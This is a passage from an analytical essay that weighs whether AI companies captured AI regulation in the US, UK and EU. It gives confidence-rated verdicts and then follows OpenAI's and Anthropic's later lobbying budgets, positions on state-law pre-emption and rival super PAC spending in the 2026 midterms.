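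People who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some businesses that make the accusation are sincere, and their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A firm that invests in AI start-ups benefits if the public comes to see every safety rule as OpenAI's attempt to serve its own interests.

The claim that attention was drawn to extreme risks describes Britain's summit reasonably well, and partly describes the White House commitments. It fits the EU Act badly, since most of the Act's requirements concern uses such as hiring and policing. It also fits poorly with Birhane and colleagues' list of the arguments that companies and officials used to justify capture. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.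 None of the 11 arguments concerns extinction or loss of control. The researchers were looking for arguments against regulation, so they might not have recorded a warning about catastrophe as one. But if talk of extinction was the industry's main way of avoiding rules, it is odd that it is missing from a list based on articles from the period of the Bletchley summit.

An AI ethics researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that the focus on generating text and images distracted people from the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war. That complaint would apply even if nobody talked about extinction.

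### Was it capture?

The first half of the capture test needs a standard for the public interest. The experts interviewed offered 14 different goals, but in 15 of the 17 interviews they said that regulation should try to prevent harm from AI, so the verdicts below use that as the standard. A reader who cares most about innovation or competition would judge some outcomes differently.

**The US Senate.** By this standard, the lack of a federal law was a bad outcome, but the evidence that company advice in 2023 caused it is poor. Altman asked for a law, the senators wrote a tougher outline than he had proposed, and Congress then failed to pass it, as it had failed to pass a privacy law. I am moderately confident that capture through the 2023 hearings and forums is unlikely. I am much less confident about the lobbying that followed, because so much of it is private.

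The companies certainly influenced the White House commitments, since they negotiated them. But a weak promise harms the public only if it replaces something better, and the administration had no law to offer instead. Three months after the commitments, President Biden turned some of them into legal duties. This was probably not regulatory capture (fairly high confidence).

UK ministers had decided against new AI legislation before Rishi Sunak met the chief executives, so the meeting can't explain that decision. The government also hired people who could contradict the companies. Regulatory capture on safety is unproven and probably did not happen in 2023 (moderate confidence). Capture is more plausible on copyright, because developers gained from the delay, but the government was also waiting for the courts, so confidence should be low either way.

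**Company safety policies.** California's legislature cited the developers' own frameworks when it passed SB 53, so their influence is documented. The outcome is disputed. The law is weaker than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed a year earlier but stronger than the voluntary system it replaced. This was probably not regulatory capture, though confidence in that judgment is low. Documents showing that companies promoted their frameworks to defeat the earlier bill would change it.

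**The EU AI Act** is the best candidate for regulatory capture. Companies asked in writing for particular changes, and several appeared in the law. Parliament had proposed that every developer of a foundation model assess risks to health, safety and rights, but the final duty covered only developers of the most powerful models. Lobbying more likely than not captured some clauses, but confidence in this is low to moderate because French and German ministers wanted to protect their own AI companies and may not have needed much persuading. The Act as a whole was not captured. Confidence in this can be high because the Act is binding and carries large fines, and the companies lost on points they cared about.

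Independent experts don't make policy, so there is no policy outcome to test for regulatory capture. Companies did pay or employ some of the people who advised governments, which is one way that capture can begin. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had more influence on specialists in frontier AI than companies did. Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture covers only industry, though they note that other special interests can influence policy in different ways. A foundation could still narrow the advice that officials hear, but that wouldn't count as regulatory capture under their definition.

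### Where the companies later put their money

Motives aren't part of the capture test, but an official deciding how far to trust an adviser has to consider them. Senators in May 2023 couldn't tell whether Altman wanted strict rules, wanted to keep out competitors, or expected nothing to happen. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* says a company can support sweeping ideas that are unlikely to pass and later claim that it warned Washington. The article is about newer proposals, but the point also applies to Altman's. A company's spending is better evidence of its motives than its testimony because the company has to give something up.

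OpenAI spent $380,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. In the same quarter, Google spent $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had very good access to officials despite very small lobbying budgets, which is further evidence that their access came from status and knowledge.

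Their lobbying budgets have since caught up. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI thus spent four times as much in three months as in all of 2023. Anthropic also outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year, $3.53 million to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021 and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million.

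Lobbying filings list the subjects companies lobbied on but not the positions they took. Anthropic's filings covered child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centers, among other things. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests for advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The antitrust protection could help companies warn each other about dangerous models, but it could also help them coordinate against newcomers. Anthropic has commercial reasons to lobby as well. PYMNTS reports that in June 2026 the government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns.

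OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare on pre-emption, meaning a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate removed the ban. OpenAI had supported it, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic opposed it and backed California's SB 53. 404 Media reported that this led David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, to accuse Anthropic of trying to bring in regulation through Democratic states. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) described OpenAI as still pushing for pre-emption in April 2026, after Congress had rejected it twice.

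A company could support pre-emption and still want strong federal rules, since it might prefer one demanding national law to fifty different state laws. But Congress had passed no such law, so the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them. Support for that ban is hard to reconcile with Altman's position in May 2023.

The split then moved into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. In early 2024, one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had singled out Andreessen Horowitz's promise of political donations, at a time when only four experts considered donations an important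 mechanism.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient of the first gift as a group that backed congressional candidates. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were only for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the group could spend Anthropic's money on education and other donors' money on candidates. Even so, a restricted gift of that size makes it easier for the group to raise and spend money on candidates.

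OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. That distinction matters legally, and OpenAI's staff evidently didn't all share Brockman's view. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he withdrew from a second planned donation of $25 million after many employees objected. But he also signed the White House Accord for OpenAI in September, so it is understandable if officials find it hard to separate his role as the company's president from his role as a donor.

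| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter oversight | Light federal rules |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners, with two races still uncalled | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's better success rate means little because, according to NDTV Profit, it backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with no real record on AI. In a Democratic primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, won a House seat with Public First's help.

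Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Infobae that all the money was on the side opposing regulation. The midterm figures show otherwise, at least for these two groups. But equal spending doesn't bring equal influence. A federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so blocking one takes far fewer allies than passing one.

All this makes Anthropic's support for regulation in 2023 look more sincere than it could have looked then. The company spent money on that support and made enemies in the White House over it. But its record is still mixed, because twelve days after it announced its first gift, version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. Anthropic may believe that only law can make such a pledge workable, or it may find rules easier to support when they bind its competitors too.

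OpenAI's later conduct makes Altman's licensing proposal look less like a firm commitment, but it doesn't prove that he was insincere in 2023. Neither Brockman's donations nor a position on state law shows what Altman expected from a federal agency that nobody had designed. There is even less evidence of what Google and Microsoft intended. They donate to both parties' campaigns through corporate committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), much as large companies with no view on frontier AI do.
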